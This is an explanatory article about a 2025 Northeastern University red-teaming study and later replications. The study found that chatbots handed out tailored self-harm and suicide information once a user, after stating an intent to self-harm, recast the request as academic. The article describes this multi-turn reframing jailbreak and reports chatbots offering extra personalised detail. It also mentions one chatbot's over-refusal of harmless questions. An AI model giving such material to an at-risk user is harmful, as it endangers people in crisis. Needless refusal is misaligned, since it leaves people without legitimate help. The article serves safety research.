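# The 2025 Northeastern University study of chatbots, self-harm and academic framing

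## What did the researchers test, and what did the chatbots do?

In July 2025, Northeastern University researchers Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca reported that several widely used AI chatbots gave information about suicide and self-harm to a user who had said earlier in the conversation that they wanted to hurt themselves. The chatbots refused at first, then answered once the user presented the request as academic. Four of the six systems tested failed at least one of the two tests. Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or find a helpline elsewhere through the international directory Find A Helpline.

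The study is about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can help with tasks like filling in a tax form or writing code but were not built for mental health care. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the conversation so far. People still talk to these chatbots about suicide. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated that around a million users a week send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

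### The intended response

In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) described how they should respond in such conversations. This was three months before the study appeared. OpenAI asked for a reply that acknowledges the person's feelings without judgement, gently encourages them to seek more support and, where appropriate, gives crisis resources, ideally local ones. The model should not diagnose, recommend a particular treatment or offer unrealistic reassurance. It should also stay in the conversation, and one of the rulebook's examples of a bad answer expresses discomfort with the subject and proposes talking about something else.

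So OpenAI's own standard called for more than a bare refusal, though it still included withholding dangerous information. According to OpenAI's August 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language instead. Separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, also check the replies, and the system automatically blocks those that go against the safety training.

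Other companies describe similar measures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a classifier over conversations on its website. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide, a banner appears with ways to reach human support. In its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, Inflection AI commits its chatbot, Pi, to acknowledging the user's distress immediately and directing them to local crisis services. It is unclear from these descriptions which measures were in place when Schoene and Canca ran their tests.

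"Guardrail" is the usual word for any training, filter or rule meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. Guardrails that come from training are less solid than the word suggests. Training makes a chatbot likely to refuse certain kinds of message, and it refuses when the text it receives resembles them closely enough. Rewording a request can weaken that resemblance, even if the information requested is the same.

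A jailbreak is wording that gets a chatbot to give an answer its guardrails should block. Some jailbreaks are strings of near-gibberish that a computer finds by trial and error. Others are long role-play scripts that people share online. Schoene and Canca used ordinary sentences, spread over several turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply). Their technique was reframing, which means presenting the same request under a new stated purpose. It takes no technical skill, and a person could do it by accident without having heard of jailbreaks.

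Standard safety tests can also easily miss this kind of reframing. Much of this testing is automated. Developers or researchers send a model a fixed list of risky questions and have a program, often another language model, score the replies. This method is fast, and anyone can repeat it on the next model and compare the results. But these tests typically use single messages, so they reveal little about a conversation in which the fourth message changes how the model treats the first.

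The alternative is for a person to play the difficult user, reading each reply and deciding what to try next. Researchers call this red teaming when the aim is to find weaknesses before someone else does. A human tester can find an approach that nobody thought to put on a list, but can hold only a small number of conversations, and the results depend heavily on the tester's judgement. Schoene and Canca tested by hand, so their study has the same strengths and weaknesses.

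### From one trial to a study

Schoene began the project alone. She is a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of Hull, and before the study she worked on automated analysis of health-related text at the University of Manchester. According to Northeastern University's *Annika Schoene*, her current research deals with ways to detect and reduce high-risk behaviour in large AI systems, including jailbreaks.

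A few months before publication, Schoene tested how well ChatGPT followed OpenAI's usage policies, according to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), a syndicated Los Angeles Times story. The policies prohibit people from using OpenAI's products to harm themselves or others. When she asked ChatGPT directly for information about ending her life, it gave her the 988 number and suggested that she reach out for help.

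In her next message in the same session, Schoene described the request as hypothetical and purely academic. Within minutes, ChatGPT produced a detailed table tailored to a fictional person she had described. According to the newspaper, the table was far more specific than anything a search engine would find in a similar time.

Schoene asked the academic question in the same session, so the chatbot gave the information to someone who had just given it a reason to withhold it. A chatbot ordinarily works from the whole conversation, and the first message was still there. If Schoene had asked only the academic question in a new window, the model would have had no sign of danger, and the result would have been the much more familiar case of a chatbot giving a stranger sensitive information.

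Schoene took the finding to Canca, who trained in a different field. Canca has a doctorate in philosophy, specialising in applied ethics, and directs the Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI, according to Northeastern University's *Cansu Canca*. She had also founded AI Ethics Lab, which advises practitioners on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The two set out to learn whether other chatbots would do the same.

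### The systems and the two conversations

They tested six systems from five companies:

- ChatGPT-4o from OpenAI, in its paid version
- ChatGPT-4o again, in its free version
- Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and composes answers from what it finds
- Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic
- Pi from Inflection AI, a chatbot designed mainly for friendly conversation

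Schoene and Canca wrote two test conversations by hand, one about self-harm and one about suicide, with the user's side scripted in advance. They ran each script once on each system. When Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) later automated the scripts for *Beyond Simulations*, the self-harm conversation came to nine turns and the suicide conversation to eleven.

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answer it should not. The same sequence occurs in the Northeastern scripts, but a person could finish those conversations within minutes, so length is unlikely to explain the failures.

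Both conversations follow the same broad course. The user first says explicitly that they want to harm themselves and asks for information that would help them do it. The chatbot refuses and, if its guardrails work as designed, offers support. The user then presents the same request as academic or hypothetical. If the chatbot answers, the user asks for further detail, and later for information that fits a description of a particular person.

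The user never withdraws the stated intent to self-harm. They don't say that the first message was a misunderstanding, or that they had been doing research all along and had put it badly. They only add an academic purpose. Someone reading the transcript from the start would have no reason to think that the user no longer wished to self-harm.

A practising doctor reviewed the medical claims in the models' answers because language models can produce confident text that is medically wrong and neither Schoene nor Canca is a clinician.

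### Results

In this study, a conversation counts as a failure if the guardrail did not hold and the model provided harmful information, though Schoene and Canca set no numerical threshold for this. The table marks these conversations "fail" and those in which the chatbot kept refusing "pass".

| System | Self-harm test case | Suicide test case |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (paid) | Fail | Fail |
| ChatGPT-4o (free) | Pass | Pass |
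| Perplexity | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fail | Pass |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fail | Pass |
| Pi | Pass | Pass |

In total, the chatbots failed in six of the twelve conversations. Four systems failed on self-harm, and two of those, paid ChatGPT and Perplexity, also failed on suicide. Some public accounts of the study differ from the table in their details. For instance, the university's own article counts four models at the start.

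Schoene and Canca concluded that the models were more ready to give information about self-harm than about suicide. This is what one would expect if companies had put most of their effort into suicide, the gravest and most obvious case. But the evidence comes from only two systems, Gemini and Claude, each of which was more forthcoming in one conversation about self-harm than in one about suicide. That suggests there may be a difference, but it is too little evidence to measure it.

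The paid version of ChatGPT-4o failed both test cases while the free version passed both, which is the oddest result in the table. A model's name evidently doesn't determine how a chatbot will behave. Companies can put different filters around the same model. By August 2025, for example, OpenAI was describing stronger automatic blocking for minors and for people who had not logged in. It is unknown whether the two versions in the test differed in this way. The results could also be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same message differently on different occasions.

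Pi refused throughout, which shows that a chatbot of that generation could keep refusing when the user cited an academic purpose. But a chatbot that refused everything on the subject would also have passed both test cases. One would also need to know how Pi would have treated a real researcher with a legitimate question before calling its guardrails better.

### How the failures differed

The answers counted as failures varied widely in severity. In the milder cases, the chatbot discussed the subject in general academic terms, giving more information than it should have given this user but directing little of it at anyone in particular. In the more serious cases, it tailored information to the person the user had described. Both systems that failed the suicide test case did this, using characteristics the user supplied to produce a practical, personalised answer.

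The objection that the information exists elsewhere is strongest for the mildest answers. Schoene and Canca accept that a determined reader could find the underlying facts in the research literature, but that literature does not gather the material, put it into plain language and tailor it to one individual on request. In Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions*, Canca points out that a researcher would not need certain conversions that the models carried out to make their answers easier to use. This seems to be the most telling result, because even a chatbot that fully accepted the academic claim had reason to stop before making those conversions.

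The way the chatbots answered also disturbed the two researchers. ChatGPT sorted its material into categories and marked them with emojis. Several of the chatbots repeatedly expressed approval that the conversation was for academic purposes. In some conversations, the chatbot offered to expand or personalise its answer without being asked. Canca told The Star that after the first few messages it was almost as if "you're conspiring with the system against yourself".

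Schoene and Canca could only infer why the earlier statement carried so little weight, because the companies do not publish the inner workings of these models. One possibility was that the model in effect no longer had access to the stated intent by the time the academic request came. They thought this unlikely, because the chatbots used other information from earlier in the same conversations. The other possibility was that the model still had access to the statement but gave more weight to the newer, academic framing. In either case, the guardrail depended mostly on how the latest request was worded, and Canca doubted that something a user could get past in about two turns should be called a safeguard.

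These results date from the spring and early summer of 2025, and the models are now old. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, the month after the study came out. By the time Schoene and Canca published their follow-up in 2026, Northeastern University was describing the ChatGPT and Gemini models from the original test as "older and largely defunct". OpenAI has since changed the behaviour that the two test cases exposed. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to let earlier signs of harmful intent affect how it answers a later request that would look ordinary by itself.

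## How reliable was the result, and does it hold for newer chatbots?

The 2025 study showed that these failures could happen, but with only one conversation per script, it could not measure how often. Two teams have since tested newer chatbots, and both found that guardrails on suicide and self-harm mostly held. One of the teams, Schoene and Canca's own, also found widespread failures on other mental health conditions.

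### Weaknesses in the 2025 paper

Schoene and Canca give two different counts of their main result in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (2025). They write in the introduction that five of the six models gave enough information to answer the user's original question in at least one test case, but their results table lists four. Four is almost certainly right, because they describe the other two models, free ChatGPT and Pi, as refusing throughout.

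Claude is a doubtful case among the four failing systems. The table marks it as failing on self-harm, but Schoene and Canca write in the text that it became somewhat more detailed partway through, listed no explicit methods, and stayed at the level of general academic information in both conversations. They marked the other conversation, on suicide, as a pass. A numerical threshold for failure would have helped here. If Claude's self-harm conversation were a pass, three systems would have failed, and five of the twelve conversations. The results for paid ChatGPT and Perplexity on suicide would stand under any reasonable threshold.

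The chatbots also did not all get the same test. Schoene and Canca slightly reworded some messages to fit a particular chatbot or conversation, and they stopped some conversations early once the chatbot had consistently refused. Stopping early makes the passes less certain, because a chatbot that refused several times might still have answered if the researchers had continued. Paid ChatGPT refused at one point in the suicide conversation, then carried on after the user repeated that the purpose was academic.

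The researchers tested the free version of ChatGPT using GPT-4o until they reached the account's usage limit, then continued with the standard ChatGPT model. Some of the free version's replies may therefore have come from a model other than GPT-4o, which makes the contrast between the paid and free versions even harder to interpret.

Perplexity began to give general information about self-harm at the second message, before the user had mentioned any academic purpose. Its guardrail was already weak at that point, so academic reframing can't explain the whole failure.

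The study also has no comparison conversation in which the user asks the academic question without first stating an intent to self-harm, so it can't show how much difference the stated intent made. The chatbots might have answered more fully without it, which would mean it had some effect but too little. Or it might have had no effect. Either would be a bad result, but they would need different fixes.

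### What one conversation can show

Suppose that a chatbot fails a script with probability p each time. The chance of getting n conversations in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean conversations, at 95% confidence, one sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Pi passed the suicide script in a single conversation, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 95%. One conversation can't exclude a rate that high, though this doesn't make it likely. After 100 conversations without a failure, the upper limit would fall to about 3%.

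A single failure is more informative, because it proves that the failure is possible and refutes any claim that the guardrail always holds. But it shows little about how often the failure happens. By the same reasoning, one failure in one attempt excludes only rates below 5%, and even that assumes the researchers fixed the script before trying it. Schoene and Canca had refined their wording through repeated trials on several models, as red teamers normally do, so their results come from wording chosen partly for its effect. An ordinary user's chance of meeting the same failure could be much lower.

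The difference between paid and free ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. If each version had a 50% chance of failing each conversation, one would fail both conversations and the other would pass both about one time in eight. Schoene and Canca describe the bypass as reliable in their abstract, but one run per script isn't enough to show that.

### The 2026 replication

In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues added the missing repetitions by running both published scripts 100 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. They also used GPT-4o to judge, for each reply, whether the chatbot had given enough information to answer the user's original question.

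| System | Unsafe replies, self-harm script (of 900) | Unsafe replies, suicide script (of 1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 12 |
| Ash | 1 | 1 |

The entry for GPT-4o is uncertain because the paper lists both a score of 100% safe and a count of 1,099 out of 1,100.

Stamatis and colleagues call the test "nearly saturated", meaning that scores are so close to perfect that it can barely distinguish the systems. This is a striking change from 2025, but Stamatis and colleagues counted replies, while Schoene and Canca counted whole conversations. Each suicide conversation had eleven replies, so GPT-5.2's twelve unsafe replies could have come from as few as two conversations or as many as twelve. By the original standard, GPT-5.2 therefore failed 2% to 12% of the time. The same calculation gives GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 1% to 3%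 on each script. GPT-5 had no unsafe replies on suicide, so the 3% limit applies to it.

GPT-5.2 was the newest model in the test and had the most unsafe replies, so it would be wrong to assume that each new model was safer than the last. The paper reports no statistical difference between Ash and any of the GPT models, with a p-value of 1 for every comparison. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the systems were the same.) A p-value of 1 cannot be right when comparing twelve unsafe replies with one. If each reply were independent, it would be about 0.003. Replies in the same conversation aren't independent, so the real figure is uncertain.

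GPT-4o's results are the hardest to explain. In 2025 its paid version failed both scripts on the single attempt. In the replication it failed in at most five of 100 conversations about self-harm and at most one of 100 about suicide. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but several differences between the tests could also explain the change in results.

Schoene and Canca withheld the specific prompts for their strongest attacks to make misuse harder, so the published scripts may be weaker than what they could have used. The replication also sent a fixed series of messages. Several later ones are requests to expand on an answer, which make little sense if the chatbot has refused to give one, and a human tester would notice this and adjust.

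The two studies also judged failure differently. Stamatis and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether a reply answered the original question, and it might well pass the kind of general academic reply for which Claude failed in 2025. They wrote the judge's instructions for this test themselves and don't report checking its verdicts against human ratings.

Finally, the researchers reached the OpenAI models through the developer interface, which sends messages directly to a model, rather than through ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own filters could change the result, though it is hard to guess in which direction. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, which covered six kinds of harm, Meta AI's consumer product gave harmful content in full in only 5% of attacks, because a classifier blocked requests before the model responded. Gemini's consumer product added almost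 no protection, and 67% of attacks on its website succeeded.

Four of the replication's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. I see little sign in the numbers that this biased the results against competing products, which did about as well as Ash on these scripts.

 

They have more of an interest in the paper's other conclusion, that audits of real conversations are a better guide to safety than scripted tests. Their own audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash found three mentions of self-harm that did not lead to crisis resources, and no such mentions of suicide risk. Clinicians reviewed only a small, pre-selected part of those conversations, so the true number could be higher. Ash also has its own risk-detection system, so the audit provides little evidence about ChatGPT. The replication did not include Perplexity, Gemini or Claude, the other three systems that failed in 2025.

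### The authors' 2026 follow-up

Schoene, Canca and colleagues later tested a wider range of chatbots and subjects. Their June 2026 paper, *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, covered 16 conditions from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, using four variants of attack. Safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. Failure rates reached 100% for conditions such as eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depressive disorder.

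The reported improvement is more credible because it comes from the people who publicised the original failures, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The replication also supports it. Northeastern University is slightly more cautious, reporting that "most models", not all, resisted repeated attempts on the two subjects.

In some conversations the researchers openly stated a fictional user's harmful intent. In others they hid it, for example by posing as a novelist doing research. Hiding the intent consistently made failure more likely. This suggests that stating the intent does make chatbots more careful, which partly makes up for the comparison missing from the 2025 study. It also means that the 2025 scripts, in which the user begins with an explicit warning, were in one respect an easy test.

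According to Northeastern University, the newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all had failure rates of 81%. Claude was the safest overall, and Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet, though the university gives no percentage for either. The older ChatGPT and Gemini models gave highly specific information most consistently. The 81% covers the whole range of mental health questions, so it is not the rate at which new chatbots give out suicide information.

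Three different chatbots also had exactly the same rate, which is odd. Thirteen out of 16 conditions is 81%, so the figure may be the share of conditions on which a chatbot failed rather than the share of conversations. The number of chatbots is uncertain too, since the paper's abstract refers to six proprietary models and the university's article refers to eight chatbots. The two older models might account for the difference, but the article also includes DeepSeek, which would not normally count as proprietary because anyone can download its models.

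The study probably ran only a few conversations per chatbot on each condition. Sixteen conditions and four variants make 64 combinations per chatbot, or 384 for six chatbots and 512 for eight. The university describes "hundreds of conversations", which would fit about one run of each combination. In that case, a 100% failure rate for one chatbot on one condition could mean four failures in four conversations, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 47%. Failures across so many conditions are still hard to explain by chance.

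The protections also did not increase with the danger of the subject. Canca said some models were much more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder. This looks more like separate fixes for individual subjects than a general ability to detect when a user is at risk. If so, a chatbot's safe responses about suicide are weak evidence that it will respond safely on subjects its maker has not worked on.

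### Why other tests give such different figures

Chatbots' published failure rates on suicide-related tests range from almost zero to more than half, sometimes for the same model. Stamatis and colleagues reran three other tests alongside the Northeastern scripts, again repeating each question 100 times. SimpleSafetyTests (Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) consists of plainly dangerous requests, each in a single message. McBain and colleagues (2025) used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made risky requests and then gave them a harmless purpose in a second message, which is closer to Schoene and Canca's method.

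GPT-5.1 took all four tests:

| Test | What the judge counted | GPT-5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (suicide, self-harm and eating disorders) | Unsafe replies | 0 of 2,000 |
| Northeastern scripts | Replies that answered the original question | 6 of 2,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (suicide and self-harm) | Replies that could enable harm or make it seem normal | 44%, then 54% after the stated purpose |
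| McBain and colleagues | Direct answers, appropriate or not | 68% |

The 68% in the last row is not a failure rate, because many of the 30 questions are harmless, such as requests for national statistics, and should be answered directly. All three GPT-5 models answered every question in the lowest risk category. Ash did so only about 5% of the time, which looks like over-refusal (declining a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one). In the highest category, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly, while GPT-5.1 did so in 14% of cases, mostly because of one question. Models have been least consistent on questions between these extremes. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* also reports that ChatGPT consistently sent people to an outdated hotline number in the original study, an error that a count of direct answers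 would not show.

The campaign group's test is more troubling because its judge checked replies for harm. But stating a purpose had no consistent effect on the suicide and self-harm requests. The rate of harmful replies rose by ten percentage points for GPT-5.1, barely changed for GPT-5, and fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. Most of the harmful replies from these models therefore did not depend on a stated purpose.

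Later tests have shifted from whether a chatbot withholds harmful information to how well it helps the user. In May 2026, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported that six major models tested by the company Mpathic mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *DistressBench*, which used 718 conversations with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median score across 25 models was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content but only 46% for de-escalation. Even when models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time, though most of those conversations still offered some route to human support. A bare refusal, which was enough to pass both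 Northeastern scripts, would do badly on these measures of help.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, came closer to a controlled version of the 2025 test. They simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When a chatbot refused a request, they copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, with the teenager accepting the refusal, asking in another way or applying emotional pressure. The copies were identical up to the refusal, so they could measure the effect of the teenager's response. When the chatbots had no special instructions about teenage users, pressure raised failure rates on substance misuse and mental health diagnosis by about 12 percentage points each.

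Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria without those instructions and 24.9% with them. The failure rate for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk was 52% in both conditions. These figures look far worse than the replication's, partly because the two studies counted failures differently. Mock and colleagues recorded a failure if a chatbot failed a criterion in any version of a scenario, and each scenario had about nine versions. A chatbot with a 5% chance of failing each version independently would fail at least one of nine 37% of the time. The replication counted single replies, which lowers the failure rate because every early refusal counts as a success.

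Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some chatbots write before replying, which bears on Schoene and Canca's question about why an earlier warning has so little effect. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it noted the risk but did not plan everything the situation required, 58% failed. These figures are rough, because an AI judge sorted the cases and written reasoning can omit some of what influences a reply. But they fit the suggestion that a chatbot can detect a warning and then give it too little weight. When the reasoning noted a risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

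## Should a stated wish to self-harm limit what a chatbot says afterwards?

Schoene and Canca think a stated wish to self-harm should limit a chatbot's answers for much longer than a message or two. They say the chatbots' first refusal was arguably correct. A user who then gives an academic purpose may be sincere and still be suicidal, so the reason for refusing still stands. They conclude that once someone has disclosed such an intention, the protection should be "significantly more difficult and laborious to circumvent". They would apply the same rule to people who disclose plans for serious violence against others.

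Schoene and Canca also stress that the user never takes back the stated wish to self-harm. This makes the failures look worse, but a rule that accepted retractions would be almost as weak, because a user who wanted the information could say that the first message was a mistake. Protection that is hard to undo would have to stay in place after a retraction, at least one made minutes later in the same conversation. Schoene and Canca ask what, if anything, should be able to lift the protection, and leave the question open.

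The right fix depends partly on why the chatbots failed. Schoene and Canca suspected that the model gave more weight to the new purpose, not that it had lost the earlier message. Transcripts can't show which happened, because both faults would produce the same replies and only the companies can inspect their models and filters. Another possibility is that the model had the whole conversation but a separate filter checked only the latest message. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to take earlier warning signs into account. That fits Schoene and Canca's explanation better than a lost message, because training could not restore a message the model never received.

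### Information that is available elsewhere

A chatbot's refusal may still be useful when a library or a search engine holds the same facts. Schoene and Canca point to the speed and tailoring of a chatbot's answers, and a chatbot also lacks the safeguards of some other sources. Schoene told Northeastern University that a patient who disclosed suicidal intent to a doctor should not leave without, at a minimum, resources, a follow-up appointment and a referral to a psychiatrist. Canca added that "there is merit in delaying the information", because suicide and self-harm can be impulsive.

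Her point comes from research on means restriction, which aims to prevent suicide by making lethal methods harder or slower to reach. Schoene and Canca cite a 2010 review by Julia Buus Florentine and Catherine Crane. The most dangerous part of a suicidal crisis is often short, sometimes only minutes or hours. When governments have restricted access to a common and highly lethal method, deaths by that method have generally fallen. In several well-studied cases total suicides have fallen too, so many people evidently did not switch to another method. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone in crisis will always find a way.

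This evidence is about physical access, though, and a chatbot controls only information. Its refusal delays a person until they find the answer somewhere else. Finding a general fact may take seconds, but putting together a practical plan for one individual would take much longer. Means restriction is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold tailored, practical detail than a general overview. Schoene and Canca tested chatbots, not people, so their study can't show how much delay a refusal causes or how many people it would protect.

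### People who hide their intent

Schoene and Canca admit that a user can easily get around their proposal by leaving out the harmful intention and giving an innocent purpose from the start. Their 2026 follow-up found that hidden intent made failures more likely.

The proposal would still protect people who say how they feel, and OpenAI estimates that there are many of them. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die may also be partly asking for help, so what the chatbot does next matters a great deal.

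A strict rule could discourage people from telling a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves. If they learn that saying so will cut them off from ordinary answers for weeks, some will hide it, and the chatbot will lose its best chance to offer support. They would have less reason to hide it if the chatbot kept talking to them, helped with everything else and withheld only the dangerous material.

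### The same question from two people

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same academic question about suicide. One is a student who has been asking for help with a bibliography, and the other said a few messages ago that they wanted to die.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 100 people who send this question are at risk, and that people at risk are 200 times as likely as others to have said beforehand that they wanted to die. For someone who has said so, the odds of being at risk rise from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about two in three. Giving an academic purpose right after a refusal barely lowers that probability, because a person at risk who still wants the answer has as much reason to give one as a real researcher does.

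The student should get an answer. Researchers and clinicians need to discuss suicide in detail, novelists write about it, and people who have lost someone want to understand what happened. A person with suicidal thoughts may want facts about treatment or about what happens when they call a helpline. A refusal can leave any of them without help, and Ash's results in the 2026 replication suggest that over-refusal is a problem in practice.

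But the student rarely needs the information that would put the other person in danger. Schoene and Canca report that in the suicide test case, Gemini responded to the academic purpose mainly by describing how ethics, history and social science study suicide. The Star described Gemini's answers less favourably, saying they included an overview of ways in which people had died. If chatbots withheld tailored, practical detail from everyone, the two users' needs would conflict much less. A stated wish to self-harm would then matter mostly for general material about methods, which a chatbot could give the student but should not give a person in crisis.

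### Developers' written rules

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, published after the Northeastern test, OpenAI (2025) similarly told its models not to encourage or enable self-harm, and neither users nor developers can override this. The models should respond supportively whenever the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person has not stated any intent. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, they should give neutral facts without detailed instructions or calculations. The rules make no exception for research, so stating an academic purpose should never get a user the most detailed answers.

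The same document comes closest to Schoene and Canca's principle in its section on illicit behaviour, which does not mention self-harm. Under that section, a model should refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another context. In one pair of examples, two users ask for the same geometry calculation about a bomb, and the model should refuse only the user who plans to build it. Refusing to help with the bomb but still doing the calculation counts as a violation. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should usually assume it is good, and it should not question the user to decide whether to help.

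In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He said OpenAI would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. Taken literally, that rule would have ChatGPT refuse a teenager who raised the subject for a school essay about a novel or out of worry for a friend. Three months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) described a less absolute approach, with "extra care" on these subjects and encouragement to seek support offline.

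Neither statement covers what ChatGPT should do if an adult discloses suicidal intent and then asks for help with such a story. The Model Spec's rule about context suggests that the disclosure should take priority. A story can also depict a suicide without including anything a reader could use to attempt one.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. A new subsection, directly relevant to the Northeastern test cases, covers how conversations and memories should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

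In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He summarised the new guidance as using context to adjust appropriately without overgeneralising. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update from KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

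Under Google's user policy for Gemini, as The Star described it in 2025, people shouldn't use the product for harm, or for health decisions without review by a qualified professional. This rule applies to users and doesn't specify how Gemini should answer a novelist. Anthropic's crisis banner avoids part of the problem because it can offer support even when it's unclear whether the user is writing fiction.

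### Possible remedies

Lasting protection after a user discloses a wish to self-harm would need a standard for what counts as a disclosure. Schoene and Canca knew of no such standard. If the standard were too broad, a song lyric or a figure of speech could trigger the protection. The protection would also need a time limit, particularly now that chatbots can remember earlier conversations. A disclosure from ten minutes ago should clearly count, but a nursing student who was suicidal at sixteen could fairly object if a chatbot still withheld her course material years later.

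Canca told The Star that a waiting period was one option, comparing it to the delays some US states impose on certain purchases. This proposal has the closest connection to the evidence on means restriction. If it applied to everyone who asked for the most sensitive material, it would also slow down people who hide their intent, and most researchers could tolerate a day's delay. Its main weakness is that users could switch to a chatbot without one.

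Schoene and Canca also propose access by verified role, with a person's credentials determining which functions they can use. This would help clinicians and academics but not most novelists or bereaved relatives. Credentials also only confirm a person's occupation, and doctors and researchers can be suicidal too. In the original study, Schoene and Canca tested Claude through an enterprise version for universities, where an academic purpose was unusually plausible, but the user's disclosure was just as serious as it would have been elsewhere.

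Companies already vary access by age. OpenAI and Google have worked on estimating from users' behavior which of them are under 18, so that they can apply stricter protections. When OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the teenage version and lets adults verify their age. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* raises the question of how teenagers and parents can contest a wrong classification. Checking professional roles would create the same problem, and it would link people's identities to some of their most sensitive questions. Altman accepts that even asking for ID to confirm age is a privacy compromise for adults.

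Schoene and Canca hope that better systems will combine human oversight with automated checks. Altman describes a similar system, in which automated tools look for serious misuse and may pass threats to someone's life to human reviewers. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. A trained person could probably judge an ambiguous conversation better than a filter can. But OpenAI's estimate of a million users a week is about 6,000 an hour, so people could review only a fraction of the conversations quickly enough to help. False alarms could also do harm, especially to a teenager who isn't safe at home.

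The remaining option is to use specialised systems for sensitive subjects, but so far there is little evidence that they are safer. Ash did about as well as the general-purpose models on the Northeastern scripts while answering far fewer harmless questions. People in distress will also often turn to the chatbot they already use, so general-purpose chatbots would still have to handle the start of a crisis well.

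### One chatbot for everyone

More broadly, Schoene and Canca think a single general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to be safe for every group, including children and people with mental health problems, while also resisting malicious users and remaining useful to people with any level of AI knowledge.

If a student and a person in danger send identical messages and reveal nothing else, a chatbot has no basis for treating them differently. Whatever general rule it follows, it will sometimes refuse the student, sometimes answer the person in danger, or both. The same is true of a specialised chatbot or a search engine. No system can be perfect, but how good one could become remains an open question.

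The study's twelve conversations add little support for the broader claim. None tested how a chatbot treated a legitimate researcher, so the study did not measure usefulness.

The authors doubted that a general-purpose language model could be both cautious and useful on this subject, at least at the 2025 level of maturity. Later results are mixed. The GPT-5 models' scores in the 2026 replication suggest that a model can be both when the topic is suicide and self-harm, which weakens the claim. Failures on other conditions in the authors' follow-up support it.

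Even a much better chatbot would make some mistakes, and someone has to decide how many unsafe answers to accept in order to avoid a given number of needless refusals. At the moment, the companies mostly decide this. Joel Stoddard, a computational psychiatrist at the University of Colorado who studies suicide prevention, told The Star that leaving it to them was "a fairly scary idea" and that society should decide.

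## How did the companies, the press and lawmakers respond?

Before publishing, Schoene and Canca reported the failures to OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic, the four companies whose systems had failed at least one test case. All four acknowledged receiving the report, but it is unclear what they did next. Northeastern University reported that none had followed up, while the Los Angeles Times reported that they had changed their models.

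### Disclosure before publication

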